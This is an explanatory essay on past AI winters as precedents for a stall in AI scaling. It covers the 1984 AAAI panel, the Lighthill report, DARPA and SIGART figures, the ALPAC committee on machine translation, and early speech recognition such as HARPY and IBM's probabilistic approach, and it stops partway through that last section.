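# Past AI winters as precedents for what would follow a stall in AI scaling

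## What a scaling stall is, and why past AI winters are compared with it

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and interest in it, fall sharply. Governments and companies have funded AI research in waves since the 1950s, and more than once they lost patience and stopped. American agencies gave up on machine translation in 1966. Britain and the United States cut AI budgets in the 1970s. In the late 1980s the market collapsed for expert systems, which are programs that make decisions in a narrow domain using rules taken from human specialists. Money and interest came back each time, sometimes only after decades and for a different kind of AI.

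Today's AI boom rests on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or solve mathematical problems. Companies have improved them largely by making them bigger. People who doubt that this can continue tend to cite the AI winters as a precedent, some as a warning of lean decades and others as evidence that AI always recovers.

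### Scaling, and what a stall in it would be

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data and larger models. A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the strengths of its connections to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually add connections, text and rounds of adjustment together, because a larger network needs more text to learn from and more arithmetic to train. Much of scaling's appeal is that developers can get a better model by spending more, without waiting for a new idea.

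A scaling stall is a period of years in which further scaling no longer brings large gains in what AI systems can do, so one disappointing model doesn't count. "Large" is a matter of judgement, so two people can look at the same test scores and disagree about whether a stall has begun.

Scaling could stall because developers keep adding computing power and data and get little in return. That was the fear in November 2024, when news outlets reported that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, codenamed Orion, was not reliably better than GPT-4 at certain tasks, and that Google and Anthropic had run into similar trouble. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, took these reports as a sign that the industry had to change neural networks fundamentally or face a "Third AI Winter". Scaling could also stall because inputs run short, if developers have used up the good text or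 the next model costs more than anyone will pay. Weak returns show up in the scores of new models, while a shortage of inputs may show up in budgets and data purchases well before it affects scores.

### Money, researchers and capability

Discussions of AI winters tend to conflate three things. A funding stall is a sustained fall in spending on a field or method. A capability stall is a sustained period in which the best systems improve little on the tasks that matter. The third is the size of the research field, meaning how many people work in it, how many students learn it and how much they publish.

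The AI industry, research funding, academic interest and technical capability can move in different directions. In 1991, when the expert systems business was already collapsing, two professional bodies for computing, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, published a model curriculum that made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every computer science student. The historian Thomas Haigh describes this in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, and adds that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the American industry was shrinking. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987, but its work on speech recognition was going well.

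Most of the latest annual figures for AI are rising. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reports that global corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% on the year before. AI-related publications in the natural, physical and life sciences grew by 26% to 28%. On Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents on practical tasks, the success rate rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. Robots, however, still managed only 12% of real household tasks such as folding clothes. Because progress varies by task, anyone who claims that AI capabilities have stalled should say which tasks they mean.

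A scaling stall concerns capability, while an AI winter is a loss of funding and interest. Sparks gives the usual argument for how the first would lead to the second. Excitement draws investment, investment pays for advances, and the advances create more excitement, until the technology reaches its limits. Pessimism then cuts funding, which leads to fewer advances and more pessimism. The argument is plausible, but it depends on every step, and the step from less funding to fewer advances is the most open to question because researchers can carry on with less money or under another name. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, people working on neural networks after the 1980s continued by calling their subject machine learning or pattern recognition.

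### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" goes back at least to the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. At the time, start-ups selling expert systems were multiplying, large companies were setting up AI groups, and anyone with a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel at the meeting called "The Dark Ages of AI". In the transcript (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he describes a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and that disaster would follow.

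McDermott then sketched a worst case, set five years ahead. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, a large military programme begun in 1983, collapses because its autonomous vehicles don't work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state effort to build a new kind of computer, fails, and the Japanese government leaves computing. The start-ups fail and the big companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so everyone renames their projects. He thought this outcome unlikely, and said some people called it the "AI Winter". The name alluded to nuclear winter, the theory then being debated that soot from a nuclear war would drastically cool the planet.

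Sparks credits Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky with coining the term "AI winter" at this meeting to describe the cuts of the mid-1970s. But Minsky is not among the five panellists that McDermott and colleagues name, and McDermott's remark implies that the phrase was already in use. He was also applying it to a future collapse. Apart from the vehicles, nearly everything in his scenario concerns budgets, companies and reputations, so he was describing a funding stall and a backlash. Haigh finds that the scenario was coming true "just as described" by the end of the decade. That makes it a good forecast about money, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems stopped improving.

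### Booms and busts since 1954

The table gives the usual chronology. Symbolic AI, in the second row, is AI built from explicit symbols, rules and logic written by people.

| Years | Boom or bust | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–1966 | Boom, then bust | US agencies fund machine translation after a public demonstration in 1954, and end their support after a critical official report in 1966 |
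| 1960s | Boom | DARPA, then called ARPA, funds early symbolic AI with few conditions |
| 1969 | Bust for neural networks | Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of simple neural networks, and money for the approach becomes scarce |
| 1973–1974 | Bust (disputed) | Britain and DARPA cut their spending on AI |
| Early 1980s–1987 | Boom | Companies buy expert systems, and Japan, the US, Britain and Europe start state programmes |
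| Mid-1980s | Revival | Neural networks regain the interest of researchers |
| 1987–early 1990s | Bust | The market for specialised AI computers collapses, and most of the companies selling them fail |
| 1990s–about 2010 | Slump | Public discussion of AI keeps falling |
| About 2012–today | Boom | Neural networks trained on large amounts of data take over the field |
| 2017–2026 | Bust and recovery inside the boom | Funding for self-driving cars collapses and then recovers |

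The dates are less certain than they look in a table, especially for the slump after 1987. The length of this slump, the best-known winter, depends on what one counts. Some chronologies end it around 2000. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump and notes that in 2010 English-language texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, with the rate still falling. Sparks dates its end to the early 2010s. Researchers were avoiding the term "artificial intelligence", so counting mentions of it makes the slump look longer.

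### Where things stand in late 2026

Measured AI capability was still rising in late 2026. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gave 125.8 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 142.3 to o1, released in December 2024. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch gave 167 to the OpenAI model of that name. The top score therefore rose about 16 points in the 21 months up to o1 and about 25 points in the 21 months after it. Epoch's editions differ by a few tenths of a point, too little to affect this comparison. The fears of November 2024 came just before the faster of the two periods.

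Scores on the hardest benchmarks rose even faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported a best score of about half a percent for any leading model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but no correction could explain a gap that large. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, which means it can no longer show whether progress has stalled.

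Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI systems are about to speed up their own development without limit. He reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If those are the tasks that matter, his case is stronger than the index suggests.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its third report, published on 10 November 2026, the panel wrote that scaling has driven the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints" (panel takeaways, quoted in Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). In a stronger paraphrase, the journalist Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that developers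 are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. Both versions describe limits on inputs, and the panel did not claim that the best systems had stopped improving. It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expected the next five to be just as surprising if that pace held.

Scores can climb while scaling is in trouble, partly because of where the computing power goes. The panel sees the frontier moving towards reasoning and "inference-time compute", the computing power that a model uses while it works on an answer. With more of it, a model can work through a problem in many steps before replying. o1 was an early model of this type, so the insiders of 2024 may have been right that training on more text was bringing smaller gains, and the prediction of a winter could still fail. The panel treats this as a move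 away from the scaling paradigm, but on the definition used here, a developer who pays for more inference-time compute is still scaling. Anyone who says that scaling has stalled therefore needs to specify which kind of computing power they mean.

As of November 2026, a capability stall in language models is hypothetical. A funding stall might come first. Constantin quotes the panel's verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way", and investors could act on that while the models were still improving.

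### Delay or reprieve

A stall in AI scaling could be a delay or a reprieve, depending on how long it lasts and how far ahead people are planning. It is a delay if progress resumes within the planning period, and a reprieve if the stall outlasts that period, so that what people hoped or feared from more capable AI doesn't arrive within it. A twenty-year slump would be a reprieve for a ministry with a five-year programme, but a delay for someone planning for the working lives of today's infants.

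Those who use the winters to argue for a delay are relying on four premises, whether or not they spell them out:

1. Earlier stalls in AI really happened.
2. Those stalls ended.
3. New paradigms ended them. (A paradigm is a family of methods that share one basic idea of how to build AI, such as hand-written rules or trained networks.)
4. A stall in language models would be a stall of the same kind.

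If the earlier episodes were only funding cuts and research continued through them, we can learn little from them about how long a capability stall lasts. If some of the stalls never ended, or progress resumed only toward a different goal, the claim that "AI always comes back" is false as it stands. If new paradigms ended the earlier stalls, the length of the next one depends on how soon somebody finds another paradigm, and spending more on the old method may not shorten it. If cheaper computers were the main cause of recovery, patience and money might be enough. A language-model stall may also differ from the earlier ones. Even Sparks, who takes the threat of a third winter seriously, concedes that the current generation of AI has delivered a usable product, which the earlier two had not.

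The first problem with the comparison is that some of the past stalls may not have happened. Haigh maintains that the "first AI winter" of the 1970s, usually the first example listed, never took place.

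## The 1970s: whether a cut in funding was a stall in research

Historians of AI usually date the first winter from 1974 to 1980. In their account, researchers promised too much in the 1960s, met a mathematical obstacle they had underestimated, and then lost their funding, first in Britain and soon after in the United States. Most of these events happened, but Haigh presents evidence that they did not add up to a winter. Little of that evidence bears on whether AI programs stopped improving.

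### The promises and the obstacle

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he declared that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". Haigh quotes this claim in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, along with Simon's forecast that more people would work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer as scientists and executives. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

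DARPA, which paid for much of this work, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or promised results. For example, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

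The obstacle was combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs of the period solved problems by search, trying sequences of steps until one reached the goal. The number of possible sequences multiplies with every extra step. The table shows this growth for a program that has ten choices at each step and runs on a computer that checks a million sequences a second. The last two columns show the same problem with only two choices at each step.

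| Steps to the goal | Sequences, ten choices | Time needed | Sequences, two choices | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 32 | almost none |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds |

Each step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster would let the program search only three steps further in the same time. Reducing the number of choices helped far more. Programmers did this by writing human knowledge into the program, such as a chess player's sense of which moves are worth considering. Researchers called these rules of thumb heuristics, but somebody had to supply new ones for each subject.

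### What Lighthill recommended

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC), which funded university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill had worked on the flow of air and water and claimed no expertise in AI. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

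Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for particular jobs such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "Building Robots", lay between them and included programs that played games or solved puzzles in a tiny artificial world. Researchers justified B as a bridge for carrying ideas between the other two.

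Lighthill found respectable but disappointing results in categories A (advanced automation) and C (computer-based study of the central nervous system), and thought that B, the bridge between them, had failed. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and speech recognition worked only with very small vocabularies. He identified combinatorial explosion as a general cause, and wrote that in theorem proving it was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Programs did well only when programmers had built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, which he counted as human intelligence rather than the machine's.

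Lighthill did discuss the best counterexample, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a conversation in English about coloured blocks on a table-top. Some researchers took new hope from it, and Lighthill called the work brilliant. But he pointed out that a large computer could only just run the conversation, and slowly, and he argued that a wider subject would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

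Lighthill's report contains no costed recommendations, although people remember it as a call to cut AI, and the published version leaves out his comments on particular British projects. In effect, he advised the council to back work in categories A and C and to expect little from B. He predicted that over the next 25 years automation research would grow closer to engineering and brain modelling closer to psychology and neurobiology, while category B would lose prestige and then money, until AI broke up as a field.

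Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that B ought to stand for basic research. He argued that its own aim was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, and that A and C could hardly flourish without it. He and Lighthill disagreed partly about the evidence and partly about the council's purpose. Lighthill judged each line of research by what it had delivered to a neighbouring field, and basic research on intelligence was bound to do badly by that standard.

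### Why the council asked him

In *What is science for?* (2020), Jon Agar, a historian of science at University College London, used Lighthill's letters and papers to ask how independent the review was. He concludes that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. He also traces the criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. Lighthill described the review as the view of a lay person after two months, and Agar found that he charged the council for 39 days.

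Agar also notes the irony that Donald Michie, who led AI at the University of Edinburgh and became Lighthill's fiercest British critic, had drawn almost the same map of the field in 1964, with a question mark on the bridge.

The council had practical reasons to doubt the Edinburgh department. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an article by the Royal Society's modern records archivist, describes a group divided over administration and access to computers. One of its senior members, the psychologist Richard Gregory, had left in 1970. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted money for expensive American computers, and the council was worried about the cost.

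Haigh goes further than Agar and writes that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's claim that the SRC steered the report is safer. On either account, the council's decision reflected quarrels in the department and the price of a computer as well as the state of AI, so the cut is poor evidence that research had stopped producing results.

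That doesn't make Lighthill's technical argument wrong. John McCarthy, who led AI at Stanford and debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973, complained that researchers had recognised combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But he was disputing the point's novelty, and the obstacle was real. Haigh himself writes that AI researchers of the period found their central problems were "NP-complete (or worse)". No known method solves NP-complete problems without explosive growth in running time in the worst cases. This general limit on search existed before anyone cut a budget, and restoring the budget would not have removed it.

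### Britain from 1973 to 1983

The British cut is the best documented part of the supposed winter, though more in words than in figures. According to Bushell, funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. The editors of the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describe a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the SRC that lasted almost a decade. Neither account gives the council's spending before and after.

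Work continued on a smaller scale, mainly at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex, some of it under another name. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had joined Michie at Edinburgh to study the mind with computers, sided with Lighthill in his published reply and coined the term "cognitive science" for the kind of research he wanted. He moved to Sussex in 1974 and later developed computer vision algorithms that, in Bushell's account, laid the groundwork for much of today's image recognition.

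The next attempt at a major British effort came in September 1982, when the research council held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that rely on stored human knowledge. The council accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey programme, a government computing research scheme that began in 1983 with £350 million. The gap was about nine and a half years until the meeting and ten until the funding began.

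British ministers launched the new programme more in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project than because of any British breakthrough. Nobody had yet overcome the combinatorial explosion, and the programme favoured software that held detailed knowledge of one subject, the approach Lighthill had found to work.

Lighthill disagreed that his report had done harm. Agar records that he wrote to the research council in November 1982 that it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by allowing the university to sideline Michie. Lighthill was not a neutral witness, however. The month before, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities in a review of British AI. Needham had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so his recommendation is harder to dismiss as special pleading.

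### DARPA's new terms

In the United States the pressure came first from Congress. The Mansfield Amendment required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. It is usually dated to 1969, but Haigh gives 1973 as the date of the law that restricted DARPA. The earlier date is well before Lighthill's report and the later one nearly coincides with it, but in either case the motive was different. Haigh attributes the law to concern during the Vietnam War that the military was gaining too much power over university research, which would have applied equally to a field making rapid progress.

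DARPA was also disappointed with its speech understanding programme, and in 1974 it cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled hearing that people at DARPA wanted some AI researchers to be "taught a lesson" by having contracts of $2 million a year cut to almost nothing. He thought his colleagues had brought this on themselves, because each new proposal had to promise at least as much as the last. By 1974, funding for AI projects was hard to get.

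DARPA kept funding AI, however, and the National Research Council finds that it provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. Its focus moved from fundamental research at a few favoured centres towards applied military research on a broader base. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a robot called Shakey, had made lasting advances in planning and machine vision, but their programme drew heavy criticism once DARPA's expectations changed.

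The link between the British and American cuts is weaker than the standard account suggests. Haigh considers it unclear how, or even whether, Lighthill's attack on one laboratory set off an international collapse in funding. Domestic causes are enough to explain the American changes.

### Haigh's count

Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI. In the 1970s, the group was the main place for AI researchers to publish news and research abstracts.

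SIGART, the ACM's AI group, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. These figures imply growth of nearly 20% a year before the report and a little over 20% afterwards. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing doesn't explain SIGART's growth. By 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

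His second source is Google's Ngram viewer, which counts words in a large collection of books. Use of the term "artificial intelligence" stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. Other evidence also suggests that the field grew in the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. American researchers founded a national association, the AAAI, in 1979.

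Even so, many people remember a winter, Haigh argues, because the cuts fell on the laboratories whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Only a few institutions had ever received large, informally agreed contracts. A researcher at a smaller university had no such contract to lose, and may have noticed mainly more colleagues and better textbooks.

This is a convincing case against a general winter. A winter means a loss of interest as well as money, and the field's membership nearly tripled in about five years. The evidence also contradicts Lighthill's forecast that AI would break up, since the field was developing a stronger identity of its own.

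But membership is a poor measure of funding. Students and programmers in other fields could join SIGART by paying a subscription, without any research grant. If total American spending on AI had stayed level from 1973 to 1978, spending per SIGART member would have fallen by almost two thirds. That could be a severe squeeze on individual laboratories, and it would not show up in the membership figures. The figures are also of little use for judging Britain, because the ACM is an American society. And they don't reflect a loss of standing that Haigh himself reports. After Simon and Allen Newell won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, 19 years passed before another AI researcher received it.

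Membership also cannot show whether programs were getting better. A field can attract students while its central problems remain unsolved, and some may join because they are unsolved. It can also improve its programs for years with few newcomers. Haigh does not claim that capability grew as fast as membership. In the Communications of the ACM column, he writes that progress "would come slowly and painfully" and that AI's methods conspicuously failed to deliver on Simon's central promises.

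### What programs could do in 1973 and in 1980

Testing for a capability stall requires comparing what the programs could do, and Lighthill's survey is a useful baseline because he was trying to record how little that was.

Chess programs improved. In 1978 Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, won one game in a match against David Levy, an international master whom Lighthill had consulted for his survey, though Levy won the match. Much of the improvement came from faster computers that let programs look further ahead. Because of the combinatorial explosion, each extra move still took several times more computing than the one before, but a few extra moves improved play considerably.

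Dendral, which Lighthill had praised, did well in chemistry by using detailed chemical knowledge to infer the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe began as a doctoral project at Stanford in the early 1970s, brought a similar approach to medicine. It applied about 600 rules to the diagnosis of bacterial infections and reached 69% accuracy on a set of test cases, according to Defense Media Network. Speech recognition also advanced, reaching a vocabulary of about a thousand words in 1976 under the DARPA programme that had so disappointed the agency.

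These gains were real and came during the supposed winter. They were also the kind that Lighthill's analysis allowed for, in narrow subjects with plenty of human knowledge built in. In 1986 he told the newsletter *Machine Intelligence News* that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

Capability improved in chess, speech and diagnosis during the 1970s, but hardly at all in general problem solving, which Simon had promised and which was the aim of category B. In 1972 Lighthill had written that a general-purpose program, able to solve problems over a wide field as people do, seemed "as remote as ever". No program could do this in 1980 either. Winograd's table-top program had not led to one that could converse freely about the wider world, and MYCIN could not answer questions outside medicine.

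The conventional end date of 1980 marks the return of money and enthusiasm, not progress in general problem solving. Lighthill reported that students of the subject had generally concluded that nobody would build a general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and they were right. A figure of about six years for the 1970s stall reflects how long American funders stayed cautious. The British funding gap lasted about ten years. The stall in general problem solving began before either cut and continued for decades after the money came back.

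## Machine translation and speech recognition: the goal returned with a different method

General problem solving did not recover when funding returned to AI around 1980, but two narrower goals eventually did. American agencies gave up on machine translation after 1966 and on speech recognition after 1976, and today millions of people use both. Researchers in both fields had been writing rules about language by hand, a method mostly replaced by programs that estimated probabilities from large collections of text and recordings.

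### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian entered the sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), on the front page of the New York Times, said there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

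The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. IBM claimed more than sixty sentences in its press release. The Georgetown linguist Paul Garvin, who worked out the rules, later listed only 49, according to John Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, plus code numbers that made the program check the neighbouring words or endings. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. The rules did little beyond choosing between two equivalents and keeping or reversing word order. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) sets them out in full.

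Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might translate in important subject areas "five, perhaps three, years hence". He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times its rules. A larger vocabulary brings more double meanings and more combinations to tell apart, and the developers had chosen their 49 or 60 sentences to avoid most of these problems.

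### What the ALPAC committee compared

Ten years later, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which paid for most of the research, wanted an outside assessment of it. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) covered the quality, speed and cost of translation, almost entirely for Russian documents that the American government wanted to read.

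The psychologist John Carroll compared the quality of six English versions of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". The human versions averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine versions 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A second group of eighteen, who could read scientific Russian, ranked the versions in much the same way.

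The committee also printed sample translations from four systems. One translated the Russian word for "onion", which also means "bow", as "onion/bow", leaving the reader to choose. ALPAC remarked that the 1954 sentences were easier to read than these. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects to that comparison because the 1954 system handled only its own prepared sentences and two of the four later systems were still prototypes. The objection is fair, but the use of prepared sentences also explains why the 1954 demonstration had misled people.

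The US Air Force's machine translation unit took 109 days on average to deliver a document. Most of the delay came from human editors correcting the output and printing it. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that contracted translation to specialists working at home, promised 50 pages in 15 days.

For cost, the committee imagined an agency whose analysts read 11 million Russian words a year.

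| Way of translating | Yearly cost | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine output, unedited | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |
| JPRS | $240,000 | Fair |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Machine output corrected by editors | $400,000 | Fair |
| Staff translators | $440,000 | Good |

Unedited machine translation took longer to read, so each additional reader reduced the money it saved. Carroll's subjects took about twice as long to read it, and ALPAC valued each reader's extra time at $10 an hour, or 80 cents per thousand words. Human translation cost $21.60 per thousand words and unedited machine output cost $7.63, a saving of $13.97 that disappeared between 17 and 18 readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of 90% of its translations, which, at one reader per copy, would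 turn the saving into a loss of about $126 per thousand words.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that every copy is read. The committee itself wanted a study of how agencies used translations, to stop them producing ones "that are never read". The calculation also uses the harsher of two reading tests. In the other, readers of unedited physics texts were only 21% slower, though they understood 29% less. Using that test's results, the break-even point would be between 65 and 85 readers. Unedited output is still the worse choice if all 175 people read their copies, but it may be the better one if most of them throw theirs away.

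Demand mattered as much as price. The committee found about 500 translators looking for work, and in an average month JPRS used about 300 of the 4,000 it had under contract. The committee concluded that there was "no emergency in the field of translation" and "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, agreed that the output was useless without editing. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come someday, but told Pierce it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would have the necessary basic knowledge.

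### What the committee recommended, and what happened to the money

The committee recommended that the government fund practical help for human translators, such as the glossaries. In a West German trial, translators without them had needed 66% more time on average. It also wanted agencies to fund computational linguistics, the scientific study of language with computers, without expecting better translations soon. Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on this at four or five centres, which was more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been averaging on machine translation.

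Few people remember that half of the report. A blogger who went back to it for a survey admitted in *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (Earning My Turns, 2008) to having forgotten that part. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, had Pierce's figures attached to the report because his colleagues feared that it would end support for computational linguistics too.

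Estimates of the old budget differ, and funding was falling before ALPAC published its report. ALPAC counted $19.8 million over about a decade. Hutchins puts American machine translation research nearer $12 million or $13 million, because ALPAC's total includes a $1.36 million linguistics project that had little to do with translation, and probably a good deal of Air Force spending on computer equipment. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, Harvard's project ended in 1964, and Air Force support fell from $2.0 million in fiscal 1964 to $0.7 million in 1965.

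Some projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Slocum (1984) counts three government-funded projects left in the United States in 1973 and none by late 1975. US government funding therefore took about nine years to disappear, and the committee sped up a decline that had already begun.

### The quiet years

People kept using machine translation while researchers avoided the subject. One of ALPAC's worst samples, full of untranslated Russian words, came from the company of Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project. Hutchins identifies the program that produced it as a likely precursor of Systran. The US Air Force installed Systran in 1970, and the European Commission followed in 1976, according to Hutchins (2014). Slocum writes that agencies put up with it because they had no other way to get information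 from Russian sources so quickly. Companies were also selling systems built on the mid-1960s technology that ALPAC had condemned.

Canada's problem differed from that of the United States because its federal government publishes in English and French. Its Translation Bureau's volume grew from 73 million words in 1968–69 to 276 million in 1981–82 (Macklovitch 1984). The bureau paid a group at the University of Montreal to automate some of this work. The group's general grammar was still incomplete, yet already so large that no computer could hold the whole program in working memory. The researchers turned to weather bulletins, which use few words and few kinds of sentence (Kittredge 1981).

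Their system, METEO, went into service on 25 May 1977 and covered the whole country from June 1978, running day and night (Thouin 1981). Isabelle (1985) called it the only system then producing high-quality translation. Isabelle put its workload at 8.5 million words a year, while Macklovitch's figure of 11,000 words a day comes to about 4 million. Either amount is at most about 3% of the bureau's output.

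METEO showed that hand-written rules could work if the subject was narrow enough, as Lighthill had said of AI programs generally, but it didn't show how to extend them to unrestricted text. Hutchins (1978) looked back over the decade and saw more sophisticated experimental systems and acceptable translations in restricted fields, but also that linguists and computer scientists ignored machine translation.

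### Pierce's letter and the HARPY program

In 1969 Pierce did something similar to speech recognition, this time alone. His letter "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, accused researchers of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", because they built devices without learning anything from them. He also argued that people make out words partly by knowing the language and expecting what comes next, so a machine that only analysed sounds would fail on ordinary speech. Bell Laboratories, where he was a senior research manager, stopped its speech recognition work until after he left in 1971.

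DARPA, by contrast, began a five-year programme in 1971, at roughly $3 million a year. It asked for a system that could understand connected speech from several cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors in fewer than 10% of sentences, and it allowed the grammar to be artificial.

Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY met the target in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood 95% of 184 test sentences from five speakers. Its designers had stored every sentence the grammar allowed in advance, as one network of sounds. HARPY searched this network for the path that best matched a recording, dropping any path that scored too far below the best one. After each word, the grammar allowed only 33 possible next words on average.

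That restriction accounted for much of HARPY's success. A program from BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, allowed an average of 196 possible next words and understood only 44% of its sentences. DARPA's target hadn't specified how hard the grammar should be, so people could argue about what HARPY had proved. HARPY was also slow, needing more than a minute of computing for each second of speech, and each speaker first had to read it about 20 sentences.

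DARPA did not fund a successor programme, although capability had risen sharply. The agency had wanted something closer to military use, and three of the four final systems had missed the target. The programme ran its full five years, though histories of AI often date its end to 1974, when the agency cancelled a contract.

### Choosing words by probability

IBM had started its own speech group, and Frederick Jelinek, an engineer trained in information theory, took charge of it in 1972. The company paid, so DARPA's decision did not stop the work. The group treated recognition as a guessing problem: given a recording A, find the word sequence W that is most probable. By a standard rule of probability, this is the sequence with the largest value of

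P(A | W) × P(W).

P(A | W) is the probability of hearing the sounds A if the speaker said W. The group estimated it from recordings with transcripts. P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W, and the group estimated it by counting words in a large body of text.

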